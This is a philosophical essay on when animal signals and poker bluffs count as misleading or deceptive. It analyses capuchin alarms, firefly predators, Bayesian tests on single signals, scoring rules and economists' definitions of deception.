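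Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25 deceptive alarms. At least one neighbour fled in 10 of the 25 cases (40%). In seven of those ten, the caller probably got more to eat, either by entering a platform that others had just left or by staying on one while others jumped off. In the other three, at least one monkey stayed and kept the caller out.

Monkeys who stay in 60% of cases aren't necessarily discounting the alarm. Wheeler notes that monkeys often respond to an alarm just by looking around, and that false alarms at the platforms made them flee nearly twice as often as recordings of honest alarms did elsewhere. A low rate of flight is therefore weak evidence of discounting without a comparison between the same calls in different situations.

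Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, made such a comparison. Wheeler had since found that monkeys competing for food ignored 70.5% of hiccups. The two researchers played recordings to 24 monkeys that were not competing for food, false alarms to half and true alarms to the rest. Eleven of the 12 monkeys that heard a false alarm reacted, as did 10 of the 12 that heard a true one. Measurements of the calls also showed slight differences at most. So the false alarms sound like true ones, and the monkeys at the platforms ignore them because of the situation.

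Wheeler and Hammerschmidt do not conclude that the monkeys discount the alarm at a platform, because two quantities in the formula change there. An alarm is less likely to be true, which lowers P(true), and a monkey that flees loses its bananas, which raises m. Either change could make the monkey stay. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt would call the response "counterdeceptive" if the monkeys take the call less seriously because of where they hear it, and "counterdistractive" if they take it as seriously as ever but have more to lose by leaving.

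On either reading the monkeys must doubt the alarm somewhat, since a monkey certain that a jaguar was coming would be unlikely to stay for a banana. It is unclear whether they doubt alarms more at the platform, as they should if they keep track of how often alarms there are false. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt propose a test with another call, the bark, which capuchins give for birds of prey and do not seem to use deceptively. If monkeys at the platforms ignore barks as well, a wish to keep the food would explain their behaviour. If they flee from barks but ignore hiccups, they are discounting the hiccup. Even that result would not show whether the discounting came from learning or selection.

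Skyrms and Barrett usefully distinguish receivers who can observe whether they and the sender have a common interest from receivers who cannot. Capuchins are probably in between, because they can see that there are bananas to fight over, but a snake may turn up at a platform too. A male firefly has less evidence, since predators and mates answer him from the same dark vegetation.

Not all monkeys respond less when food is at stake. In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging band with ten cameras at a feeding site. They found deceptive alarms, most often from adult females, and the other monkeys responded more when competition was high. They found no direct evidence of any defence against the false alarms, so if these monkeys do allow for them, their behaviour does not show it.

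### Evolutionary lag

When receivers can adjust only through selection, they may go on responding for many generations in a way that suited earlier conditions. Fallis and Lewis don't object to calling the signal misleading during this time, since their argument about ratios applies only once the males' probabilities have adjusted to the new conditions.

By both rules, however, a predator's flash stops misleading the males before they are fully adapted. Suppose that successive generations of males behave as if the probability of a predator after a flash were slowly rising from 0 towards 1/3, while their prior for a predator stays at 1/6. By the logarithmic rule, a predator's flash stops misleading them when the probability after the flash reaches 1/6, halfway to the correct figure. By the Brier rule, it stops only when that probability reaches about 0.27. At the payoffs used here, males approach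 the flash throughout, so their behaviour would not show when it stopped misleading them by either rule.

A case from North Carolina suggests that lag can last for decades. Scarlet kingsnakes are harmless, but they have bright bands like those of the venomous coral snake, and predators avoid both. Coral snakes died out in the Sandhills region around 1960, and after that every banded snake there was harmless. *Problems for Predictive Information* reports that Akcali and Pfennig examined kingsnakes collected in the following decades and found that the imitation in the Sandhills had become more precise. If predators had adjusted quickly, looking like a coral snake would have lost its value. Kingsnakes in other regions did not change in this way, and neither did similar snakes in the Sandhills that imitate nothing.

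The most likely explanation is that predators kept avoiding banded snakes, and avoided the best imitations most. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the snakes and not from observing their predators. Some predators may have ranged into areas where coral snakes survived, and could then have been right to avoid the bands everywhere. But if they hunted only in the Sandhills, neither learning nor selection had yet adjusted their response.

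The case also shows that we must use the receiver's own probabilities, or those that fit its behaviour. In the Sandhills after 1960, a banded snake was never a coral snake, so by the actual frequencies the bands made it less likely that a snake was venomous. *Problems for Predictive Information* points out that a theory like Skyrms's, if it uses only actual frequencies, implies that the bands carry no misinformation, even though they still keep predators away. If we use the probabilities that fit the predators' behaviour, the bands make it more likely that a snake is venomous, and they mislead the predators.

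Lag can also persist, because senders can change too. Females of one *Photuris* species can imitate the answers of four kinds of prey, and El-Hani and colleagues describe an arms race in which both the signals and the defences against them grow more complex. Drongos change their false alarms within a day. A babbler that has learned to discount one soon hears another, and Flower and colleagues think this could continue until the babbler has learned to discount every call the drongo has.

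## Testing each sending of the signal instead of the average

A signal that informs a calibrated receiver on average can still sometimes move his probabilities the wrong way, so being right on average may not protect him from deception. Sobel (2019) makes this point in *Lying and Deception in Games* about a model in which an informed, biased sender advises a receiver. At equilibrium the receiver is not deceived "on average", but in some states the sender's message leads him to a worse decision than another message would have. The receiver knows this will sometimes happen, but he could prevent it only by ignoring the sender altogether, which would leave him worse off.

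### A test for single sendings

To find out which sendings mislead, one can rearrange Bayes' rule:

P(state | signal) / P(state) = P(signal | state) / P(signal).

A signal multiplies the probability of a state by how often senders use the signal in that state, divided by how often they use it overall. A sending therefore lowers the probability of the true state exactly when senders use the signal less often in that state than they do overall. Under the logarithmic rule, these sendings are misleading.

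With two states, a signal's overall rate lies between its rates in the two states. If those rates differ, the signal misleads whenever someone sends it in the state where it is rarer. It never misleads if senders use it in only one state, or if it is equally common in both and so carries no information. With any number of states, if senders in one state always send the signal, it cannot lower the probability of that state, because the overall rate cannot exceed 1.

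### A bluff in poker

Sendings fail this test in a simple poker game. Two players, the bettor and the caller, have put a total of 1 unit into a pot. The bettor looks at his hand, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. The caller's hand beats weak hands and loses to strong ones. The bettor can check, and then the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet 1 more unit. If he bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 unit of her own, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse this game for any size of pot and bet, and describe a last round of five-card stud that comes close to it.

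In the table, the first number is what the bettor wins from this point on and the second is what the caller wins. The pot belongs to neither of them yet.

| Bettor's hand and move | Caller folds | Caller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, bets | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Weak, bets | 1, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Strong, checks | 1, 0 (no decision) | |
| Weak, checks | 0, 1 (no decision) | |

At equilibrium the bettor bets all his strong hands and half his weak ones, and the caller calls half the bets. Neither can gain by changing alone:

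- With a weak hand, a bet wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average of 0. Checking also earns 0, so he may as well bet half of these hands.
- With a strong hand, a bet earns 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5, against 1 for checking.
- Out of 100 hands, the bettor bets 50 strong and 25 weak ones, so a bet comes from a weak hand one time in three. Calling earns the caller 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as folding.

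The general formulas in Friedman (1971), *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, give the same rates for a bet as large as the pot.

The bettor bets half his weak hands but three-quarters of all his hands. A bluff therefore multiplies the caller's probability for "weak", the true state, by 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, which lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3. This happens with every bluff, even though she knows exactly how often he bluffs. Her belief becomes less accurate on any measure, because with only two states, any probability the true one loses goes to the false one. She loses about 0.58 bits from a bluff, and gains about 0.42 from a bet on a strong hand and 1 from a check. On average she gains about 0.31 bits, so the calibrated caller does learn something overall.

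Bluffs can mislead by much more than this. When the bet equals the pot, the caller is indifferent between calling and folding only if one bet in three comes from a weak hand, however common weak hands are. If three hands in four are weak, the bettor should bluff with a sixth of the weak ones under Friedman's formula. Each bluff then lowers the caller's probability that the hand is weak from 3/4 to 1/3.

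Bluffing raises the bettor's average winnings, although a single bluff earns nothing on average. If he never bluffs and the caller knows it, she folds to every bet, and he wins the pot only with his strong hands, for an average of 0.5. If he bluffs with half of his weak hands, he averages 1/2 × 1.5 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.75. The extra 0.25 comes from his strong hands, which win an additional unit whenever she calls to catch a bluff.

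If he bet every weak hand, she would call every time and his average would fall back to 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A bet would then give her no information, so it would not mislead her. If she responds as well as she can, he does better by bluffing at any rate between never and always than by playing honestly, and each of those bluffs misleads her.

Misleading the caller also helps the bettor, because the caller is willing to fold only if the bet lowers her probability that the bettor's hand is weak to 1/3. If the bet left that probability at 1/2, calling would earn her 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and she would always call.

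### Signaling System 1.2

Signaling System 1.2 is the equilibrium at which Fallis and Lewis accept that the sender deceives. It has the same females and payoffs as Signaling System 1.1, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal. In System 1.2 each type has its own signal, but terrestrial females send the terrestrial signal only 7/9 of the time and the amphibious signal 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females send the amphibious signal 7/9 of the time and the terrestrial signal 2/9 of the time. Aquatic females always send a third signal.

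When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the male's probability for her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, because a third of all females send that signal but only 2/9 of amphibious ones do. The new probability is 2/3 of the old one, the same ratio as for the bluff. The male's best choice is still the beach, which earns him 8, while dry land would earn him 7/9 × 10, or about 7.8. After the amphibious signal, the beach beats the water by the same margin. Females of every type get 10, the most they can get, so this is an equilibrium.

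With three states, a drop in the probability of the true state does not by itself show that the receiver has become less accurate on every measure, because the signal also rules out a false state, "aquatic". Fallis and Lewis therefore compare the male's probabilities before and after the signal with an intermediate set: 2/3 for terrestrial, 1/3 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. His probabilities after the signal, 7/9, 2/9 and 0, are less accurate than the intermediate ones, since they give less to the true state, amphibious, and more to a false one, terrestrial. His starting probabilities of 1/3 each are at least as accurate as the intermediate ones, since they give the true state the same probability and spread the rest evenly. So the signal has made him less accurate by every measure that formal epistemologists have proposed.

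This argument shows that the signal misleads, but I doubt that it shows deception. The male goes to the beach after either signal. If the terrestrial and amphibious females used a single signal, as in Signaling System 1.1, he would still go to the beach and everyone's payoff would stay the same. On average he is better informed in System 1.2, where he gets about 1.08 bits per female, compared with 0.92 in System 1.1. He has no use for the extra information, and the females gain nothing when the signal misleads him.

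Fallis and Lewis themselves require that the misleading be no accident, and they use this requirement against Skyrms. In another of their games, a female sends a misleading signal that earns her 4, although she could earn 12 with a signal that misleads nobody. She benefits by Skyrms's standard, because she would have earned 0 if the male had known her type, but selection would work against the signal. For System 1.2 they reply that the females' strategy is part of an equilibrium and earns 10, compared with an average of 4.7 for always revealing their type. But the strategy in System 1.1 also earns 10, and they grant that selection would neither increase nor reduce the misleading signal. They also point out that many other equilibria of the game include misleading signals. This makes it less surprising that a population would reach one, but it does not give the signals a use. Birch's *Altruistic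 deception* requires a deceiver to exploit the receiver by eliciting some behaviour, and it is hard to see what behaviour the misleading elicits here.

Their further example, Signaling System 3.2, is better in this respect, although it is not an equilibrium. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 5 if the male takes her for a terrestrial one, and 2 if she sends the signal that she shares with aquatic females. Selection therefore favours the terrestrial signal. When 2/7 of amphibious females send it, each one that does so lowers the male's probability for her true type from 1/3 to 2/9 and leads him to an act that earns him 0 instead of 2. His response is the best available throughout, so only the females can still gain by changing.

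A mating game in Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2018), *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, has an equilibrium in which a misleading signal changes what the receiver does. A quarter of males are high quality and the rest are low quality. A female gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. All high-quality males give a costly display, and so do a third of the low-quality ones. Before seeing whether a male displays, she would put the probability that he is low quality at 3/4 and expect only 0.5 from mating, so she would refuse. After a display, that probability is 1/2, mating and refusing both earn 1, and she accepts half the time.

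Each display by a low-quality male thus moves the female further from the truth and raises his chance of being accepted from zero to one half. Shea and colleagues call this deception if she accepts and attempted deception if she refuses. Half of all bluffs would be only attempts in the same sense. Fallis and Lewis agree that this is deception.

Such equilibria may be common in nature. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study a game in which a child can signal to a parent that it needs food. At the partly honest equilibrium, needy children always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and the parent sometimes responds. Biologists have usually explained honest signals by a cost high enough to deter cheats, which makes the equilibrium fully honest. Kane and Zollman simulated 1,000 random versions of the game for each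 kind of equilibrium, with 1,000 random starting populations for each version, and found that the partly honest one was much more likely to evolve. At that equilibrium, healthy children signal less often than children overall, so by the test above every signal from a healthy child misleads the parent.

### Bad luck under a sound policy

An objector can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the bettor deceived the caller. The caller saw a bet and gave a weak hand a probability of 1/3, which was correct on her evidence. No other policy would have served her better. She was unlucky that this hand was weak, as people with sound policies sometimes are. A smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast makes a fire seem more likely when there is none, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

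The objector is right that a misleading signal need not be deceptive, but the bluff may differ from the smoke detector. Suppose a machine bets all strong hands and, at random, half the weak ones. A caller would face the same probabilities against the machine as against the bettor, so a test based on probabilities alone cannot distinguish them.

The machine and the bettor make false bets at their respective rates for different reasons. The machine would keep the same rate whatever callers did. The bettor looks at his hand before he acts, and his best rate of bluffing depends on how bets affect callers. If he bet half the pot instead of the full pot, a call would be cheaper and he should bluff with a third of his weak hands instead of half. If callers began to call more than half of his pot-sized bets, he should stop bluffing, and if they called fewer than half, he should bluff with every weak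 hand.

The objector might answer that at equilibrium a bettor with a weak hand earns 0 whether he bluffs or checks. He has no reason to prefer bluffing on this particular hand and might as well toss a coin, so the caller is misled by chance after all. Fallis and Lewis's distinction between rewards for an individual signal and rewards for a whole strategy helps here. A single bluff earns no more than a check, but a strategy with bluffs earns 0.75, against 0.5 for one without them. The coin decides which weak hands will mislead the caller, but the bettor is responsible for the fact that some of them will, because he purposely follows a strategy that includes bluffs.

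In animals, natural selection can maintain false signals because of their effect on receivers. In Kane and Zollman's model, healthy children that signal do better as long as most parents respond, so they become more common. Parents that never respond then do better, and once enough parents have stopped responding, signalling without need no longer benefits healthy children. Populations circle around the equilibrium, and the false signals persist because of their effect on parents. *Deception as mimicry* defines deception by an effect of this kind. A deceptive trait has the function of causing a false state in the receiver. Such a function can come from natural selection or from human intentions, but the smoke detector's false alarms don't have one.

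I think this answers the bad-luck argument in the cases of the bluff and the low-quality male's display. The argument still works against Signaling System 1.2, where the females gain nothing from the misleading signals, even as part of a whole strategy.

One could still insist that deception requires the receiver to hold beliefs that are irrational given what he knows about the sender. Sobel observes that deception would then be incompatible with equilibrium by definition. But then a poker player could not deceive an opponent who knew his bluffing rate and responded correctly.

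### Why the firefly passes the test

The predator's flash passes the test whatever the exact numbers of mates and predators, because every predator flashes. Bluffs are therefore counterexamples to the general claim that correct expectations protect a receiver from deception, but they do not count against Fallis and Lewis's verdict on the firefly.

The bettor has to check some of his weak hands, because otherwise the caller would call every bet. Predators have no reason to hold back, since at these payoffs males approach flashes even when every predator flashes. With other numbers, the bettor would have no reason to hold back and the predators would. If at least two hands in three are strong, then in Ferguson and Ferguson's solution the bettor bets every hand and the caller always folds. He then wins the pot with every weak hand, even though his bet does not change the caller's probabilities.

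Now suppose predators are common. Of 900 patches, 150 hold a mate, 450 a predator and 300 nothing. If all the predators flashed, three flashes in four would come from predators and males would stay away. Suppose also that each flash slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Then, in one equilibrium, 100 of the 450 predators flash. A flash comes from a mate with probability 3/5 and from a predator with probability 2/5, so the male's expected payoff from approaching is 3/5 × 6 − 2/5 × 9 = 0. He approaches just often enough for a predator's expected gain from flashing to offset the loss. A predator's flash lowers the probability he gives to a predator from 1/2 to 2/5, so it misleads him exactly as a bluff misleads the caller.

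In the original forest, too, predators would mislead males if few enough predators flashed. If a share f of the predators flash, the overall rate of flashing is 1/3 + f/6. A predator's flash lowers the probability of a predator when f is below this overall rate, which happens when f is less than 2/5. By the Brier rule, the flash misleads males up to a share of about 3/4. Oddly, this means predators could stop misleading males by luring more of them. That makes sense as a claim about information, because a flash is stronger evidence of a predator when predators flash more often, but it is harder to accept as a claim about deception.

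Part of the oddity depends on how one divides the states. Suppose that only the hungry fifth of the predators flash. A flash then lowers the probability of "predator" from 1/6 to 1/11, but raises the probability of "hungry predator" from 1/30 to 1/11. A reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* raises the same difficulty about people. Suppose that 49% are good and truthful, 49% are evil and truthful, and 2% are evil liars. If a stranger answers "yes" when asked whether he is good, the probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but the probability that he is evil at all falls from 51% to about 4%. Someone looking for a friend usually cares about the second probability.

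If the states are divided finely enough, any false signal passes the test. Even a bluff raises the probability of "a weak hand that the bettor has decided to bet", from 1/4 to 1/3. To prevent this, one can count two states as different only if they differ in something that matters to the receiver apart from the signal. The caller beats every weak hand, whether or not the bettor has decided to bet it, so "weak" is the right state for poker. For a male firefly, a predator that has just fed is less dangerous than a hungry one, so "hungry predator" is a separate state and the flash passes. In the crowded forest, predators that stay dark are as dangerous as those that flash, so the right state is "predator" and the flash fails.

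A signal can also pass the test and still look deceptive. In another comment on the same essay, someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of the witnesses want to help and name the right direction, while the rest want to hinder her and name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic rule the answer has not misled her. But her probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and she walks directly away from the object. Under the Brier rule, the answer is misleading. The firefly's flash leaves the ratio of mates to predators unchanged, but it also raises the probability of a false state by more than that of the true one, and the male acts on the false one.

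## Choosing what to compare the receiver's beliefs with

Whether a signal misleads depends on how one measures inaccuracy, since the logarithmic and Brier rules give different results for the hostile witness. It also depends on which states one distinguishes and on what one compares the receiver's new beliefs with. So far the comparison has been with his prior beliefs, but some authors prefer to use what he would have believed after a different signal, or after learning the whole truth. A male firefly can be perfectly adjusted to the predators and still count as misled under some of these choices.

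### Two measures of inaccuracy

The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all the states:

inaccuracy = Σ (cᵢ − wᵢ)².

Here cᵢ is the probability that the receiver assigns to state i, and wᵢ is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. A receiver who is certain of the truth scores 0, and one who is certain of a falsehood scores 2. When the witness says "south", the searcher's score rises from (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75 to (2/3)² + (2/3)², or about 0.89.

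In the original forest, both rules find that a predator's flash makes the adjusted male more accurate. His Brier score falls from about 1.06 to 0.89. The rules disagree where predators are rarer. Suppose that out of every seven patches three hold a mate, one holds a predator and three hold nothing. Mates and predators all flash, and males still do well to approach, since this earns them 3/4 × 6 − 1/4 × 9 = 2.25 on average. A predator's flash then has this effect:

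| State | Before the flash | Squared error | After the flash | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator (true) | 1/7 | 36/49 | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Mate | 3/7 | 9/49 | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| Nothing | 3/7 | 9/49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.102 | | 1.125 |

By the logarithmic rule the male gains about 0.8 bits, because his probability for a predator rises from 1/7 to 1/4. By the Brier rule he ends up slightly worse off. The flash has ruled out "nothing", but three-quarters of that state's probability has gone to "mate", which is also false.

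The Brier rule therefore contradicts Fallis and Lewis's premise that ruling out a false state in this way does not make beliefs less accurate. Fallis and Lewis say that nothing in their paper depends on which measure is correct. This is true of their games with different types of female, where all the states start out equally likely, but not of fireflies in general. If half the patches are empty, the Brier rule counts a predator's flash as misleading whenever fewer than about 23% of flashes come from predators.

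The gap between the rules widens as predators become rarer. Suppose half the patches are empty and only one flash in a hundred comes from a predator. When that predator flashes, the male's probability for a mate rises from just under 1/2 to 0.99. His probability for a predator doubles, from 0.5% to 1%, so he gains one bit under the logarithmic rule. His Brier score worsens from about 1.49 to 1.96, nearly the worst possible. A male who is 99% sure of a mate when a predator is waiting seems clearly to have been misled.

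### Whether to reject the Brier rule

Fallis and Lewis (2016) had kept the premise and rejected the Brier rule because of such cases. The figures 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 come from a draft of *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress* by Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson. In the published version, Lewis and colleagues (2024) look for real examples in the history of science.

One of them is the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887. Physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and the experiment tested whether the Earth moves through the ether or drags it along. The result ruled out movement through the ether. There is no ether, but a well-informed physicist of the time might have given that possibility a probability of 0.04 and each of the other two 0.48. After the experiment, the physicist would give 0.08 to no ether and 0.92 to an ether that the Earth drags along.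 The physicist's Brier score rises from 1.38 to 1.69, so by this rule a famous advance in physics made physicists less accurate.

A defender of the Brier rule can answer that the physicist was unlucky. Updating by Bayes' rule gives the best expected Brier score on the evidence, but not the best score every time. Lewis and colleagues find it very implausible that the Michelson-Morley experiment was a mishap. Bad luck better describes the case of a male firefly who meets a predator.

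Some philosophers also hold that it is better to spread one's errors evenly over several falsehoods than to concentrate them on one. Lewis and colleagues do not deny this, but they think the Brier rule gives this consideration far too much weight. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls Fallis and Lewis's conclusions "somewhat hasty".

Dunn (2019), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, replies that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, and recommends Brier-like rules that give some propositions more weight. Microbes cause childbed fever, so physicians who blamed it on particles from corpses were still wrong. But they were closer to the truth than those who blamed bad air, because they knew that doctors carried the disease on their hands. Lewis and colleagues grant that weighting can handle this case, but say it can't handle the case of the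 ether.

It would not settle the firefly's case either. In the forest with seven patches, a predator's flash makes the male certain that something is there, which is true. It also raises his probability that a mate is there from 3/7 to 3/4, which takes him further from the truth. Whether he is closer to the truth overall depends on how the two propositions are weighted, and the second surely matters more to a male deciding whether to approach.

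The simple logarithmic rule avoids the problem because it ignores how probability is spread among the false states. But philosophers who use accuracy measures also want to use them to prove that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and Lewis and colleagues suspect that no measure can both support that proof and avoid the problem. A fuller logarithmic rule, which also penalises the probability given to each false state, has the same problem as the Brier rule. Under this fuller rule, a predator's flash would mislead males in a forest where eight patches in ten hold a mate, one holds a predator and one holds nothing.

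The examples from science are good evidence against the Brier rule as a general measure of progress, but they count for less in a theory of deception. A physicist who moves from one false hypothesis to another can keep testing the second, whereas the male acts on his false hypothesis at once.

### What approaching seems to be worth

The comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* that describes the searcher makes the more basic objection to the logarithmic rule that a receiver acts on all his probabilities together, weighted by what is at stake in each state. It therefore suggests looking at how a signal changes the payoff the receiver expects. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, similarly remarks that a distorted picture of the payoffs may matter more to a receiver than a distorted picture of the probabilities.

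In the original forest this suggestion changes the verdict. Before the flash, the male can expect approaching to earn him

1/3 × 6 − 1/6 × 9 − 1/2 × 2 = −0.5,

so he would stay away. After the flash he expects to earn 1, and he approaches. If a predator is there, the true figure is −9. The flash has moved his estimate in the wrong direction, although his probability for a predator has doubled.

Seeing the signals still reduces the squared error of his estimates, averaged over all patches, from 27.25 to 25. So correct expectations again protect him on average, but not every time.

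A drawback of this measure is that the shell game would also fail it. If the player could bet only on the first cup, finding the third one empty would make a losing bet look better to her.

It also gives a mixed result for the amphibious female who shares a signal with terrestrial ones. The male's estimate for the beach rises from about 5.3 to 8, his actual payoff there. But his estimate for the water falls from about 6.7 to 5, though he would have got 10 there. He would have taken her to the water without the signal, so her signal lowers his payoff by 2. She seemed harmless when the only test was whether his probabilities became more accurate.

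### Leaving out the empty patches

All the information the male gets from the flash comes from ruling out "nothing". Suppose he already knows there is a female in the patch, perhaps because he has seen her move. She is then a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Both kinds of female always flash, so the flash doesn't change these probabilities. He gains 0 bits instead of 1, his Brier score stays at 0.89, and his estimate of what approaching will earn stays at 1. Since his beliefs don't change, the flash cannot count as misleading on any measure.

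In the forest with seven patches, the disagreement between the two rules disappears in the same way. A male who knows that a female is there assigns a probability of 1/4 to a predator and 3/4 to a mate, both before and after the flash.

Leaving out the "nothing" state to simplify the model would change the game. A male who knows that a female is there would approach even without a flash, so the predator would gain nothing by flashing. The predator's flash works because the male does not know whether anything is in the dark vegetation. The states should include every possibility that he cannot yet rule out and that affects what he should do.

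Under the Brier rule, whether a signal misleads also depends on how finely one divides the false states. Suppose we divide "nothing" in the original forest into four equally likely kinds of empty patch, such as those with a moth, a beetle, a spider or only leaves. The male's Brier score before the flash drops from 1.06 to 0.87, because he has spread the same probability over more states. His score after the flash is still 0.89, so the flash now misleads him. This division does not affect the result under the logarithmic rule.

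The restriction used earlier for predators helps here too. If a moth and a beetle would mean the same wasted trip for the male, there is no reason to count them as different states. Without a restriction like this, a supporter of the Brier rule could make the predator's flash misleading just by listing more things that might be in an empty patch.

### What else the sender could have signalled

Sobel does not compare the receiver's new beliefs with his prior. By Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Call the message that she sent m and the other one n. Then m is deceptive if, for some n and some p less than 1,

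beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × (beliefs that give the true state no chance).

Sending m instead of n is like diluting the receiver's beliefs with completely wrong ones. (The definition requires that n leave the true state some probability.) The definition does not depend on who gains, so it is an alternative to other accounts of misleading and does not replace the requirement that the sender benefit.

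A receiver who knows the sender's strategy perfectly can still be deceived in this sense. A poker bluff is an example, because a check would have shown the caller that the hand was weak.

For the firefly, the result depends on which signals the predator can send. Suppose first that she can only flash like a mate or stay dark. At equilibrium every predator flashes, so a male who sees no flash assigns a probability of 0 to a predator being there. Staying dark would not have brought him closer to the truth, so the flash is not deceptive under the definition. The definition even implies that a predator who stayed dark would deceive him, since he would be certain that the patch was empty.

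That sounds absurd, because she would be doing him a favour. Sobel treats harm separately, and calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an act that served him better. With only these two signals, the predator can damage the male without deceiving him. Her flash leads him to an act by which he loses 9, and he would have lost nothing if she had stayed dark.

Now suppose that she can also give the flash of her own species, and that males know that only *Photuris* gives it. That flash would make a male certain that a predator was there. After the imitation, he assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a predator and 2/3 to a mate, which is a mixture of one part truth and two parts falsehood. So the imitation is deceptive, even though the only change is that the predator could have identified herself. Males have the same beliefs after seeing the imitation as before,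 and predators are no more common.

The result for mates is rightly different. A real mate gives the same flash, but she has no other signal that would make the male surer that she is a mate, so she does not deceive him. The logarithmic rule treats the two senders alike. Sobel's comparison also gives the same result whether or not one includes "nothing" among the states.

Sobel has two reasons for not using the prior as the baseline. If a receiver's beliefs are wrong in the same way whatever the sender does, a message can count as deceptive relative to the prior even though it has no influence on him. And if a receiver interprets every message badly, the sender may have no way to avoid deceiving him by that standard. Both problems arise only if the receiver has not adjusted, so neither applies to the calibrated male.

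A third difference does matter for the receiver who discounts signals. If someone who could reveal everything reveals only a part, the receiver knows more than he did at first, but less than he might have. This is deceptive by Sobel's definition, but not if the receiver's beliefs are compared with his prior. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines support Sobel's view, since they state that leaving out information can be deceptive. They also require an effect on the consumer, which Sobel would discuss under damage.

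The weakness of the definition is that its result can depend on how receivers would interpret signals that nobody sends. Imagine that *Photuris* had no flash of her own but could invent a new one. Fallis and Lewis say that an invented signal would have no meaning for the receiver and would leave his probabilities unchanged. Compared with that signal, the imitation is not deceptive, because it at least rules out "nothing". But if males took any unfamiliar flash for a predator's, the imitation would be deceptive. The two kinds of male behave identically as long as nobody sends an unfamiliar flash.

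Sobel's results show how general this is. In the standard economic model of a biased expert who advises a decision-maker, any pattern of states and decisions that can arise at equilibrium can arise without deception. Some of these patterns can also arise with deception, if the decision-maker has suitable beliefs about messages that the expert never sends. For real animals, it is therefore best to compare a signal only with others that the receiver encounters. A flash that *Photuris* females give to their own males would qualify if *Photinus* males see it often enough for selection or learning to have shaped their response.

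### What the receiver expects the sender to do

Other economists choose a baseline that rules out deception at equilibrium. Eilat and Neeman (2022), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, say that a sender deceives if she departs from the message her equilibrium strategy prescribes and so gives the receiver different beliefs from those he should have had. They reason that a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani also treat false beliefs as beliefs that do not fit the equilibrium.

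Their opening example shows how far this is from Sobel's view. The state is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The receiver wants to choose the act that matches the state, while the sender always wants act 1. If deceiving the receiver would lower her payoff so much that she never departs from what he expects, her best strategy is to send "1" whenever the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0, and to send "0" otherwise. After a "1", the receiver thinks the two states are equally likely and chooses act 1. The sender therefore gets the act she wants two-thirds of the time, although the state is 1 only one-third of the time.

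In a third of all cases, then, the state is 0 and the sender says "1". The receiver's probability for the true state falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and he chooses the wrong act, which he would not have done without the message. The message is misleading by both the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule. It is deceptive by Sobel's definition, since a "0" would have revealed the state, but not by Eilat and Neeman's, because the sender has kept to the strategy the receiver expected.

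By this standard the predatory firefly deceived males only at the beginning, when they still expected predators to stay dark. This agrees with Fallis and Lewis, but for a different reason. The definition suits Eilat and Neeman's study of how a sender's reluctance to break a norm of communication affects what she can communicate, but it is less suitable for predators and prey, who share no norm. Eilat and Neeman's reason also doesn't apply to the adjusted male. He believes the flash to some extent, since he gives a mate a probability of 2/3, and he approaches because of it.

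### Withholding and deceiving

One can also compare the receiver's beliefs with the whole truth, whether or not the sender has a signal that would reveal it. Chisholm and Feehan's view that keeping someone from knowing more can be deception relies on this baseline. Marc Hauser, who wrote about deception in animals, and Fallis, in 2015, held similar views. Other philosophers, including Thomas Carson and James Mahon, distinguish keeping someone from knowing more from deceiving them, though Carson allows that withholding information sometimes also misleads.

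Almost every signal leaves the receiver with beliefs that fall short of the whole truth. Even after a real mate's flash, the male still assigns a probability of 1/3 to a predator. The mate gains nothing from his doubt, since he would approach her just as readily if he knew what she was, but the predator does gain from it. If deception also requires that the sender benefit, this baseline gives the intuitive result that the predator deceives the male and the mate does not.

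Comparing the caller's beliefs with full knowledge of the cards gives a worse result in poker. When the bettor has a strong hand and bets, the caller's probability for a strong hand rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is closer to the truth. But she still has some doubt, so she sometimes calls and loses 1, whereas she would have folded if she had seen the cards. The bettor therefore profits from what he has withheld, and an honest bet on a strong hand would count as deception. Sobel's definition avoids this because the bettor's only other signal is a check, which would have made her certain that the hand was weak.

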